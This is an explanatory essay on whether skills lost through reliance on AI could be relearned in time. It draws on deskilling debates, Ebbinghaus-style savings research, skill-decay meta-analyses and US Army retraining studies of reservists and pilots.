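# Could lost human skills be relearned quickly when needed?

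## The claim that lost skills can be relearned, and what it has to show

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person or group. Concern about it dates from the late 19th century, when factory machinery began to replace hand labour, according to *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM. The concern has revived as people hand more of their writing, programming, diagnosis and analysis to artificial intelligence (AI). A common reply is that such losses need not last, because people would relearn a skill if they needed it again. How far that is true depends on what remains of the skill when the need arises, and on how long people can manage without it.

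People stay good at a task by doing it. The worry is that when AI does it for them, they get worse from lack of practice, and their successors, who would once have learned on the easy cases beside an older colleague, never learn it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on dividing work between people and AI agents, warns of both outcomes. Some doctors now use the term "never-skilling" for never acquiring a skill because a machine did the work during training. The industrial psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the sequence in 1983. In Vivian Voss's paraphrase, the people who supervise automated plant today rely on the competence of the manual operators before them, and the next generation will have no such competence to rely on.

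Competence means the ability of a person, team or society to do a task to a stated standard without the aid in question. A doctor who finds growths only with software running may serve patients very well and still lack this competence. Much of the recent discussion relies on one colonoscopy study, which Cash, Kelly and colleagues describe in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026). Endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in about 28.4% of patients in the three months before an AI detection aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after. The study was observational and did not track individual doctors, as The Week's *‘Deskilling’* notes, so it cannot show whether any of them got worse.

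Researchers have studied never-skilling in experiments. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help averaged about 50% on a later quiz, while those who learned without it averaged 67%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, a measure of the spread of scores that researchers use to compare effects across studies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average unassisted learner did better than roughly three-quarters of the assisted ones. The field evidence is more mixed. During outages, customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant kept part of the speed they had gained with it.

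These figures all concern losing a skill or failing to gain one. How long it takes to regain a lost skill has been studied less. Cash and colleagues list refresher training among their open questions, and Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the colonoscopy study, said in Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet.

### The optimistic reply

The reply usually comes as a remark in passing. Spelled out as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

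1. Humans are general learners. Losing a skill does not damage the ability to learn it.
2. The knowledge is on record, in textbooks, manuals, film and code.
3. AI can teach it cheaply, to as many people as want to learn.
4. Need creates motivation. People neglect a skill while a machine covers for them and work hard at it once the machine does not.
5. So a society can recover a skill when it needs to, and the loss costs at most a delay.

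Carlo Ludovico Cordasco, of the University of Sheffield, comes closest to making the whole argument in *No, AI won't deskill students* (2026). In June 2026 the University of Chicago announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The philosopher Eric Schliesser complained about the contract, and he explains in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)* (2026) that Cordasco's essay was partly a reply to him. Cordasco argues that if AI is bad at a task, students still need the skill, and examiners who mark down poor work will push them to build it. If AI is reliably good at the task, he says, students no longer need the skill, and losing it harms them no more than losing long division harmed people with calculators. He accepts that a student may need a skill and find out too late, but blames that on lax marking, which predates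 AI. He also grants that some things are easier to learn early, though people can often pick them up later.

That is good support for the premise about motivation in places like universities, where students take tests every few weeks, but weaker support elsewhere. A firm that judges only finished output doesn't give its staff the same motivation, because AI-assisted output looks fine. The half of the dilemma in which AI does the job well and people can let the skill go holds only while the AI stays available.

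The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025) that most deskilling is benign over the long run. Telegraphers' fluency in dots and dashes disappeared with the telegraph lines, for example, and few people mourn it. He also argues that not everyone has to hold the skills that people seldom need but must have in a crisis. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation after years of neglect because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS, and a few officers who can use a sextant may be enough. This supports the claim that lost skills can be relearned, because if a few people keep a skill, others can learn it from them. But Appiah does not say that people can relearn anything on demand, and he worries about what he calls erosive deskilling, the decay of basic capacities with no gain in return.

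Cash and colleagues offer cautious support for the premise that humans are general learners. They distinguish skills, such as arithmetic or flying, from the basic cognitive abilities that skills depend on, such as working memory and selective attention. Decades of attempts to train those abilities have mostly improved performance only on the trained task. They reason that if the abilities are so hard to raise, disuse may not easily lower them either. This inference is plausible but indirect. Schooling is associated with modest changes in basic ability, and nobody yet knows what effect years of handing work to AI from early childhood would have. The premise therefore looks safer for a fifty-year-old radiologist than for a child who has never worked anything out alone.

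Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work and is now building an education company, wants AI to teach everyone as well as a human tutor once taught him Korean. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that she found out within minutes what he knew and always gave him the next thing he could manage, so that he felt he was the only constraint on his own progress. He thought the AI models of that time were not close to doing this. Even with an ideal tutor, learning would take some minimum time, since the pupil still has to do the remembering and practising.

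Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the fullest argument for doubting that lost skills can be relearned in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that more than a hundred billion people have lived and have spent on the order of a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or about ten years each. This effort kept civilisation going by passing its knowledge to each new generation. Written records help only when somebody learns what is in them. Once machines can run civilisation by themselves, the practical reason for passing the knowledge on disappears, and Russell expects the change to be "very hard to reverse". He also sees a tragedy of the commons, in which years of arduous study to match a machine may look pointless to any one person, but the whole species loses its autonomy if everyone reasons this way.

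An optimist can answer part of this. The trillion person-years measure the effort it took to pass all of human knowledge through every generation so far, and recovering one skill would not take that much. If the machines failed, people would also have a practical reason to learn again. Russell gives a deeper version of his doubt in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. He argues that scientific curiosity does not come naturally to people, but grew over thousands of years in a culture that rewards learning with grades, accolades and prizes, mostly because learning was useful. If learning stops being useful, that culture may decay fast. On that view, a crisis would bring back the need at once, but the habits of study and the institutions that turn need into competence would take much longer to return. This is conjecture, but it does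 show that the optimist's fourth premise requires more than fear or necessity.

Wolfgang Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives a more immediate reason to doubt that lost skills can be relearned quickly. Rohde argues that firms see plausible AI output, conclude that they have replaced the human capability behind it, and stop hiring juniors. This erodes a capability that is slow to build and difficult to restore, and much of it was never recorded. Rohde synthesizes other people's findings and does not measure how long restoring it takes.

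### Four states of loss

People disagree partly because they have different losses in mind. "Lost skill" can refer to the skills of a surgeon returning from two years in management or to a craft whose last master died in 1950. These cases are very different, so the discussion needs to distinguish four states.

A person out of practice once met the standard but has stopped doing the work. Much of the skill usually survives in memory, so relearning it takes less time than learning it did at first, an effect psychologists call savings. They also remember what good work looks like and can tell when the skill is coming back. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says the remedy for deskilling is straightforward in principle and consists of bringing back the practice that AI displaced.

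People who were never taught a skill have nothing to refresh, so they need the full course and someone to teach it. They may be as capable as their elders who were taught it, but results from those elders are a poor guide to how they would do. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. On a later task without AI, mainly the seniors kept an advantage, and the juniors showed no average gain.

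When an organisation's team disperses, its members may all still be competent, but the organisation loses the working arrangements and knowledge they shared, such as who checks whose work, which supplier's parts need a second look, and why somebody designed the system that way fifteen years ago. For this reason, Riva and colleagues treat an organisation's capability as more than the sum of its employees' capabilities. Retraining each person separately would not restore the organisation's capability.

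A skill is hardest to relearn when it has no living practitioners. Learners then have records and perhaps surviving equipment, but they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners use but have not written down and often cannot. Appiah retells an example from Shoshana Zuboff's study of pulp mills in the 1980s, where operators judged pulp by whether it felt slick or sticky. A beginner can read in a manual to feel for slickness, but with nobody there to confirm when they have felt it, they have to learn by spoiling batches.

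Evidence about one of these states does not carry over to the next, because each success depends on something the next state lacks. Refresher courses work quickly when people still remember much of the skill, so their speed does not predict how quickly people who never had the skill could learn it. Success in teaching beginners depends on teachers who can practise the craft, so it does not predict what would happen where no such teachers remain. Even skilled individuals may not form a working organisation. Failures do not carry over either. A failed attempt to revive a dead craft from its documents would be no reason to think that a rusty pilot cannot get sharp again in a week.

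Two mathematical models lead to the same conclusion, though neither is based on a measured recovery. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), skill regrows slowly when little is left and faster once there is something to build on. One parameter represents the capacity to relearn from almost nothing. When it is set to 0.25, meant to represent what remains in individual minds, recovery takes 28.0 units of time. At 0.01, meant to represent the loss of institutions, recovery takes 77.8 units, nearly three times as long. The units do not convert into months, so only the ratio is meaningful, and it follows from the values the modellers chose.

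*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population whose members choose between working with AI and working alone. Switching to AI takes no effort, but going back requires rebuilding skill, which gets harder the longer someone has used AI. Of two populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users, one can return fully to independent work while the other adopts AI completely, depending on whether the expertise belongs to people who still work unaided or to people who have switched. A profession's average skill level would therefore be weak evidence of whether it could recover.

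### The time test

The reply's conclusion was that a loss costs at most a delay, so the thing to check is whether the delay is affordable. Relearning succeeds if

time to notice the need + time to assemble teachers, records and equipment + training time ≤ time available.

Training time runs until enough people meet the stated standard, which may be well after the first person does. Time available is how long society can manage without the skill before serious harm occurs. If two steps overlap, the weeks they share are counted only once.

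In a hypothetical hospital laboratory, software reads all the blood films, and no technician has read one by eye for years. Then the software's supplier goes out of business. The managers take 2 weeks to accept that the software is not coming back, 4 weeks to find a retired technician, a teaching set of slides and working microscopes, and 12 weeks to train the staff. Relearning the skill therefore takes 18 weeks, which is fast enough if a neighbouring hospital can take the samples for 26 weeks, but not if it can take them for only 6.

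The two cases involve the same skill, learners and teacher, and differ only in how much help the neighbour can give. That help may be least reliable when the laboratory most needs it, because a neighbour that used the same software would have lost it on the same day. If the laboratory has only 6 weeks, noticing and assembling take up all of that time before the first lesson. A tutor twice as fast would cut the total to 12 weeks, which is still too long. Cheap AI teaching mainly shortens the training, and perhaps the search for records.

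The time it takes to notice a lost skill may be the least certain of the terms. *AI as Teammate* rates deskilling as the most visible way for AI-assisted training to go wrong, because people start failing assessments they used to pass. But that is true only where someone still assesses them without the AI. Otherwise, the combined output of person and machine stays high while the person's share shrinks, and Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling will be visible only in hindsight. Better AI makes the loss harder to notice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a model of how firms invest in workers' skill, includes the old paradox of automation, in which a more reliable machine needs its human backup less often and so gives the backup less practice. A simple remedy is to switch the system off now and then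 and see what people can do.

Cordasco accepts the main consequence of the test, which is that in an emergency a skill can be needed sooner than anyone could learn it. For those cases, he would have society train a few surgeons to operate when the equipment fails and a few pilots to fly when the automation fails. Appiah's sextants are an example of the same policy. The policy is sensible, but it keeps skills from being lost rather than relearning them, and it requires choosing the skills and paying the people years ahead, while the machines still work and the expense looks unnecessary. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, doubts that people will keep that up. He observes that exertion is tiring, and that even if machines held back their help so that humans stayed in shape, people might well build slightly more helpful ones.

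## How much of a lapsed skill memory keeps

The time people save when relearning a skill depends on how much of it they still remember, including memories too weak to use. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a way to measure this in 1885, and psychologists still use versions of it.

### Learning the same thing twice

Ebbinghaus was his own only subject. He wanted material with as little meaning as possible, because verses from Byron's *Don Juan* had proved too uneven, so he made up nonsense syllables and arranged them in rows of 13. Then he did the following:

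1. He read a row over and over at a fast, fixed pace until he could recite it in order without a mistake, twice running. He did the same with the other rows until he had learned a list of eight, and noted how long the list had taken.
2. He left the list alone for a set time, which ranged from about 20 minutes to 31 days.
3. He learned the same list again to the same criterion and noted the time.
4. He compared the two times.

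The comparison gives the savings as a share of the original learning time:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a skill took 40 hours to learn and 24 to relearn, the savings are (40 − 24) / 40, or 40%. Savings are zero if relearning took as long as learning did, and 100% if there was nothing to relearn. If the 12 weeks of training in the hypothetical hospital laboratory were a beginner's course, technicians with savings of 40% would finish it in a little over 7 weeks.

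Ebbinghaus's curve was based only on his own memory, so Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*. Dros, then 22, spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. He counted the repetitions he needed to get each row right once. Murre and Dros compared his savings with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

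| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

All four people forgot a great deal within the first hour and much less after that. Ebbinghaus's savings fell by 42 points in the first 20 minutes but by only 13 points between the first day and the thirty-first. After a month, Dros's savings were only 4.1%, compared with 20% to 26% for the others. He had learned all the lists for that delay near the start, when he was learning fastest, so relearning them could save less time. Correcting for this raises his figure to 13.7%, which is still well below the rest. Murre and Dros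 can only guess why, but he may forget more over long periods.

Ebbinghaus also fitted an equation to his results:

savings = 1.84 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

Here t is the delay in minutes and the logarithm is to base 10. For 31 days the equation gives 21%, which matches his result. Extrapolated far beyond his data, it gives about 17% after a year and 14.5% after ten years. He called the equation a shorthand for results he had found only once, so those figures aren't reliable enough for planning a retraining course. But if forgetting does slow down in this way, the difference between how much is kept after one year and after ten may be fairly small.

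### What a recall test misses

A recall test measures only what a person can bring to mind, so someone whose memory is slightly too weak to recall gets the same score as someone with no memory at all. On a relearning test, the person with the weak memory finishes sooner.

*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. In 1954 Richard Atkinson, a co-author, ran experiments in which 84 people learned sequences of adjectives, and he had to know the sequences perfectly to score the answers as people spoke. Sixty-seven years later he learned two lists of words from those experiments, each half in the original order and half scrambled. Over 15 passes through the lists he correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order, though he had no sense that any of the words came from his dissertation.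 His colleagues rightly call the result anecdotal, since it comes from one man and two lists, and they doubt that he would have recognised the old sequences if asked.

Research on foreign languages shows the same thing with more people. Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer (2019), in *Bridging the Gap Between Second Language Acquisition Research and Memory Science*, review studies in which people relearned "forgotten" foreign words much more easily than they learned new ones. People also lose the ability to produce a word before the ability to recognise it, so a test can show heavy loss or almost none depending on which it measures. In *Savings in the relearning of mission vocabulary* (2012), 304 missionaries who had returned from Japan and Korea showed the largest savings (the advantage of relearning old words over learning new ones) then on record for vocabulary. Their advantage seemed to shrink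 with time, although the people with the longest gaps were also older. It was larger in those who still knew more words.

Mickan and colleagues conclude that forgotten foreign words mostly remain in memory but become hard to retrieve. One cause is interference from other languages. In one of their experiments, people learned Spanish words and then practised naming half of the same things in Dutch or English. They later had more trouble recalling the Spanish for that half, and were still slower at it a week later. If skills behave like words, years of doing a job in a new way could harm the old skill more than years of not doing the job at all. That would be bad news for people who supervise software doing their former work, but findings about vocabulary are weak evidence about professional skills.

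Savings can also overstate how much someone remembers. Murre and Dros imagine a person who can learn a row of 13 syllables in a single reading but always forgets it within ten minutes. A recall test the next day would put that person's memory at zero, while the savings method would put it at 100%, because they again need only one reading. For anything people learn very quickly, high savings are therefore weak evidence of memory.

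### Why slow learners can save as much as fast ones

Psychologists gradually stopped using the savings method. Subjects needed a lot of practice before their times settled, and times to reach one perfect recitation varied too much to be reliable. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, argue for bringing it back. They prove that savings, unlike recall scores, do not depend on how strong the memory initially was or how long it took to form.

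The proof is short. Suppose that memory strength grows by an amount r for every minute of study, and that a learner needs L minutes to reach the criterion. The strength at that point is rL. After a delay t, a fraction f(t) of it remains. The learner then studies for another L₂ minutes and gets back to the criterion, so

rL = rL·f(t) + rL₂

Dividing by r and rearranging gives

(L − L₂) / L = f(t)

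The left side is the savings, and the right side contains only the fraction of the memory that survived the delay, since r and L have dropped out. A fast learner and a slow one should therefore show the same savings after the same gap, provided their memories fade at the same rate. The slow learner still needs more hours to relearn the skill, because the same percentage applies to a longer course.

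Murre and Chessa check the idea against another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he repeated lists a fixed number of times on one day and learned them fully the next. Learning on the second day took 1,270 seconds with no repetitions the day before and 454 seconds with 64. His savings after one day were 33.7%, so each second of study on the first day should have saved about a third of a second on the second. A straight line based on that figure alone accounts for 99.75% of the variation in his times. Sixty-four repetitions were about twice as many as he needed to learn a list, so practice beyond that point kept reducing the next day's learning time at much the same rate.

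The proof assumes that strength grows linearly with study, which looks reasonable for Ebbinghaus's lists. But in many skills, such as typing and surgery, people improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A hypothetical skill might take 40 hours to learn, with half of the improvement coming in the first 10. Someone who loses half of the improvement and regains it at the original pace has to repeat the slower 30 hours. They have kept 50% of the performance gain but save only 25% of the training time. People often relearn faster than that, as the vocabulary studies show, but researchers can't calculate savings from a performance score. This is a problem for the largest body of evidence on skill decay, because nearly all of it consists of performance scores.

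### How fast performance falls

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement, from laboratory tracking tasks to resuscitation. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use. Speed and scores that combined speed with accuracy each fell by 0.06. People lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for combined scores.

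Those half-lives depend on the gain from training and an initial loss, as well as the monthly rate. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the article, gives the figures. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The line that best fits the later losses starts at a loss of 0.25 standard deviations and adds 0.08 a month, so the loss reaches 0.77 after six and a half months, about half of the gain. Someone who was average at the end of training would fall to about the 16th percentile of the freshly trained group within 9 to 12 months.

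There are good reasons not to extend the line to the point where people would lose everything they had gained, which would be about 15 months for accuracy and 27 for speed. Of the 493 delays in Tatel's main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. He left out two delays of five and ten years because they would have skewed the calculation. A curve fitted the accuracy results better than the straight line, but he rejected it because it implied that people improve during some periods without practice. The length of the delay also explained only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results and 5% in the speed results. The averages give reason to expect skills to decline within months, but they are a poor guide to any particular skill.

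It is less clear which skills fade fastest. The standard earlier source, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, covered 189 results from 53 articles on both mental and physical tasks. By Tatel's account, it found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Accuracy again declined more than speed, with losses of 1.02 and 0.33. Tatel redid the analysis using studies from the same years but only skills with a physical component. Within the first week, he found an accuracy loss of 0.13 standard deviations, where Arthur and colleagues had found an overall loss of 1.01. He suspects that much of the difference comes from tasks he excluded, such as memorising nonsense syllables.

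The skills that people now hand to AI, such as reading scans, drafting contracts and writing code, are mostly mental. The 2025 rates of loss may be too low for these skills because they describe physical ones. The 1998 figures may be too high, because the parts of a radiologist's knowledge are connected, unlike the syllables in a list. Tatel found some support for the second point, since accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and skill at complex tasks tended to last better than skill at simple ones. He could not separate the two effects, because real-world tasks are usually more complex. He also found no reliable difference between medical, military and sporting skills.

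He did find that when people had some chance to perform the task during the gap, even in an earlier test, their accuracy fell by about 0.06 standard deviations less per month, a difference equal to most of the average monthly loss. He found no such benefit for speed, perhaps because there were too few studies.

### After fifteen years or more

A few studies have tested people long after the straight line would reach zero. In *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill* (Ammons, 1988), 13 men returned to a task they had last tried an average of 15.5 years earlier, as students at the University of Montana. Each man tried to keep the tip of a stylus on a small metal target on a turntable that spun once a second. Both times, they practised for three eight-minute periods with five-minute rests. Two comparison groups did the same with a one-week gap.

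The returning men had originally needed 17.3 minutes of practice to reach their best performance. After 15.5 years they needed 8, a saving of 54%. In the first eight minutes they improved as slowly as beginners, though from a higher starting point. After a five-minute rest, they scored about 95% as much in the next period as the people who had been away for a week.

Ammons concluded that the participants had forgotten nothing. He argued that people normally do better on this task after a short rest, and that a very long gap removes this boost until they have practised and rested again. Whether or not he was right, his retention figures ranged from 54% to 99% depending on which stretches of practice he compared, so a single "percentage retained" can't be trusted without knowing how it was calculated. The original practice had also lasted only 24 minutes, and the saving was about nine minutes.

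Longer training has lasting effects too. Tatel describes some of the first experiments on skill retention, in which the investigators were their own subjects. One of them, Swift, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another, Hill, returned to typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was past 80. People in these early experiments could not match their old performance at first, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to reach it.

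Denis Cousineau is the other case that Maxcey and colleagues report. In 1998 and 1999 he spent 74 hour-long sessions searching displays for unfamiliar symbols, circles with spokes sticking out. After 22 years without practice, he initially responded about as fast as in his twelfth session, and he quickly approached his old best. The extra time he needed for each additional symbol on the screen was close to its final level from the start. When the researchers gave him new symbols of the same kind, he had to learn to search for those, which he did somewhat faster than the first time. But most of what he had kept was specific to the symbols he had practised.

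The largest of the very long-term studies, Bahrick's (1984) *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people on the reading, vocabulary and grammar of Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used the language since. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, then stayed level for as long as 30 years before a final decline. Bahrick estimated that people either forgot an item within about six years or kept it for more than 25, with almost no items in between. The amount of lasting knowledge, which he called the permastore, depended on the level of Spanish people had reached and the grades they had received.

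The final decline in Spanish may have more to do with age than with disuse. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) make this point about a similar study of memory for names and faces, in which retention dropped at the 47-year mark, when the subjects were in their late sixties. The distinction matters little for most questions about relearning, because a profession recalling its lapsed members would mostly be calling on people of working age.

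Bahrick's finding that better students kept more is compatible with Murre and Chessa's view that savings don't depend on how strong a memory was at the start, because he is describing an amount and they are describing a fraction. If two people each keep a third of what they knew, the one who knew more has more left. For a profession that has let a skill lapse, this suggests that once the first few years have passed, the depth of the original training matters more than the length of the gap. A radiologist who read scans unaided for 20 years and then stopped for ten may be a better prospect for retraining than one who read them for a single year and stopped for three. That is an inference from Spanish learned in school, though, and Bahrick's study measured what people still knew, not how quickly they could have relearned the rest.

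### The first attempt and the tenth

The long-term results look far more encouraging than the meta-analyses, partly because they measure different things. Tatel and Ackerman point out that this difference is easily blurred because most retention tests consist of several attempts. People start relearning as soon as they begin the test, so an average over the whole test mixes what they had kept with what they are relearning.

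Tatel's example is a golfer tested on ten putts after a long break. The first misses by more than two feet and the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. The average looks good, but the first putt, the only one made before any new practice, was poor. Tatel used only the first attempt or first block of attempts where a study reported them separately, but many studies did not. His data show signs of this problem, since people performed better after the gap than before it in 378 of 1,352 results. Most of those gaps were a week or less, when a test can serve as further practice, but 122 were longer than a week.

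Relearning is probably not the only cause. Some people will have practiced during the gap without anyone recording it. Others worked more slowly on their return and made fewer mistakes, so they would seem to have improved if only mistakes were counted. All three would make skills seem to last better than they do, so the meta-analyses are more likely to underestimate monthly losses than to overestimate them.

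How much this matters depends on what the skill is for. If a clerk has to go back to doing accounts by hand, a bad first afternoon does little harm, and rapid improvement is what the employer hopes for. Someone giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation may not get a second attempt, and Tatel notes that the first compressions can decide whether the patient lives. A skill with high savings still fails the time test if the time available is shorter than even a brief course of practice. An organisation that wants to know whether its people could relearn a skill in time would have to record each attempt separately, from the first until the person is back to standard, which few of the studies did.

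### How far the findings reach

Ebbinghaus recited syllables, Ammons's subjects followed a dot on a turntable, and Cousineau looked for spoked circles. These tasks were narrower than a profession and had obvious standards, and learners could see at once whether they had succeeded. A doctor deciding whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy draws on thousands of past cases, no two alike, and may wait months to learn whether the decision was right. Studies of recalled soldiers and returning pilots come closer to that kind of work.

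The method also depends on people learning the same thing twice, as Ebbinghaus did with his list. A nurse who returns after ten years finds new drugs, equipment and rules, which she has to learn from scratch. Some of what she remembers may get in the way. Her retraining could therefore take much longer than her memory of the old job would suggest.

Only people who once learned a skill can relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. A senior developer who has let AI write the code for five years probably still has this advantage, but a junior who has only ever worked with AI does not.

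## How quickly trained people recover after years away

Armies sometimes recall former soldiers in an emergency, so they have a practical reason to find out how fast people relearn. The US Army's Individual Ready Reserve consists mostly of people who have finished active service but can still be recalled. They usually get no training in the meantime. In June 1993 the Army brought 126 of them, all volunteers, to Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri to rehearse a mobilisation. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, measured what skills the reservists had kept and what they regained.

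### Five days at Fort Leonard Wood

The main results concern combat engineers, who lay and remove mines, set explosives and help build bridges. Ninety-nine took part, and the researchers analysed the 76 who completed all or most of the training. The volunteers had left active duty between 7 months and more than 10 years earlier. Half of the 76 had served at least one full tour. The others were National Guard and Army Reserve soldiers whose active duty had lasted three to nine months, long enough to learn the job. Hardly any civilian work resembles a combat engineer's, so few can have practised at work.

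The retraining went like this:

1. The soldiers took a written test on their job.
2. They trained for five days, getting up at 4.30 in the morning and finishing at 10 at night. The first two days went mostly on fitness, rifle shooting and general soldiering, and the last three on 18 engineering tasks.
3. Before teaching each task, the instructors offered an immediate test to anyone who thought they could still do it. They showed everyone else the steps, let them practise and then tested them all at the same time, with each soldier working alone against a time limit. There was about one instructor for every six soldiers.
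4. The soldiers took a second version of the written test, with different questions.

Very few soldiers agreed to be tested immediately, and those who did generally failed. After the demonstration and practice, soldiers who had served a full tour did 85% of the tasks without a mistake or any help, and those with only entry training did 81%. When instructors prompted the ones who got stuck, the pass rates rose to 97% and 94%. An engineer sent straight from home to a minefield would probably have made mistakes that the same engineer avoided a few days later.

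Soldiers counted as proficient if they scored at least 70% on the written test. The share who were proficient on the tasks they trained for rose from 38% before the course to 63% after it. The table covers the 70 soldiers with an aptitude score on file. "Higher aptitude" means at or above the 50th percentile on the Armed Forces Qualification Test.

| Group | Soldiers | Proficient before | Proficient after |
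|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 18 | 78% | 100% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Entry training only, higher aptitude | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Entry training only, lower aptitude | 22 | 9% | 36% |

After the course, 75% of the full-tour soldiers were proficient, against 53% of those with entry training only. By aptitude, the figures were 93% and 43%. (The summary by Wisher and colleagues gives 47% for the lower group, but their detailed results work out at 17 soldiers out of 40.)

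The full-tour soldiers had most of their advantage before the course began, since 61% of them were proficient on arrival, compared with 15% of the others. The course did more for the people with less experience. Among them, those with higher aptitude ended up level with active-duty engineers of similar aptitude who had answered the same questions at the end of a first tour of two to three years. Full-tour soldiers with lower aptitude gained almost nothing on the written test, but in the hands-on tests they did 82% of the tasks without help, close to the 87% for full-tour soldiers with higher aptitude. The aptitude test is also written, so it may partly predict who does well on written tests.

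Practising some parts of the job did not revive the rest. The average score on questions about tasks the course left out was 48% both before and after it. The Army's full refresher course for combat engineers had 31 tasks. The hands-on tests came straight after the teaching, when a soldier could pass by copying what the instructor had just done. Wisher and colleagues doubt that the soldiers who needed the most prompting could have repeated the task on their own afterwards, and nobody retested them weeks later. The researchers also warn against applying the results beyond step-by-step procedures.

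### How much the years away matter

The Army's rule was to recall the people who had left most recently first, because it assumed that those who had been away longer would need more retraining. Wisher and colleagues compared the engineers who had been away for up to two years, two to four years and more than four years, and found no significant difference between the groups on the written or hands-on tests.

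A further analysis in the same study, using the exact number of months away, did find a significant effect on written scores after training, although aptitude had a stronger one. Among the lower-aptitude soldiers with entry training only, those away for up to two years did 81% of the tasks without help, and those away for more than four years did 68%. The groups were so small that the gap could be due to chance. The researchers left the remaining volunteers, who were carpenters and masons, out of the main analysis because their testing conditions were poorer. Among them, those away for more than four years scored about nine points lower than the others, both before and after the course. Wisher and colleagues rank time away third, behind a full tour and aptitude, which seems fair as long as the ranking isn't taken to mean that time away has no effect.

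Evans (1992), in *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, gives one reason why time away can look unimportant. He followed a company of 241 infantrymen whom the Army recalled for the 1991 Gulf War and gave 10 days of refresher training. To pass the rifle test, they had to hit 23 of 40 targets. About three-quarters passed at the first attempt. After up to three more attempts, all but four of the 204 with recorded scores had passed, which was about as good as soldiers in active units.

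The reservists' scores were related to how long ago they had last passed the rifle test, but not to how many months they had spent in the reserve. Men who had passed it within the past year averaged 27.1 hits, while those who had last passed it more than two years earlier averaged 22.2, just below the pass mark. A soldier can be in uniform for years without firing much, so the date he left the Army is a poor measure of how long he has gone without practice. Similarly, a radiologist who works every day but has not read a scan without software for five years would count as five years out of practice at reading scans unaided.

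Nobody in that company had volunteered, and many resented being there. They took a fitness test on the first morning, and only 51% of those who attempted every event passed them all. Several admitted that they were trying to score exactly the minimum. Men who felt negative about the recall averaged 185 points, compared with 204 for the rest. The optimistic reply depends on need creating motivation, but here the Army needed the soldiers, most of whom wanted to go home. But their resentment made no measurable difference to their shooting.

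### Pilots who stopped flying

Flying a helicopter is harder than tying knots or laying a mine, and most of the former pilots the Army retrained in 1982 had been away longer than the engineers. Cross and Szabo (1986), in *Human Factors Research in Aircrew Performance and Training*, describe the trial of a 19-day course for 47 reservists at Fort Rucker, Alabama. The reservists had left active service 1 to 19 years earlier, with a median of 7.5 years. Half had logged more than 1,600 flying hours, and the least experienced had logged 235.

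On a first test flight, the 47 pilots performed 14% of the tasks to standard. They then needed an average of 17 flight hours to pass a test of basic flying, and 7.6 days to finish ground school. All of them passed the basic stage within the 19 days, and 24 also completed a second stage of tactical and special manoeuvres. Pilots who had been away longer needed more hours, and those with more flying experience needed fewer.

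A year later, 24 of the 47 came back. Most of the others had clashes with their civilian jobs or had joined reserve units. The returning pilots performed 45% of the tasks to standard on the first flight but still needed 14 hours to pass the basic test. The comparison with the previous year's 17 hours is rough, because that figure is an average for all 47 pilots, but the earlier course seems to have improved the first flight much more than it shortened retraining. This is a reason to doubt military planners' assumption that retraining time rises in proportion to how much people have forgotten, which Wisher and colleagues observe has little evidence for or against it.

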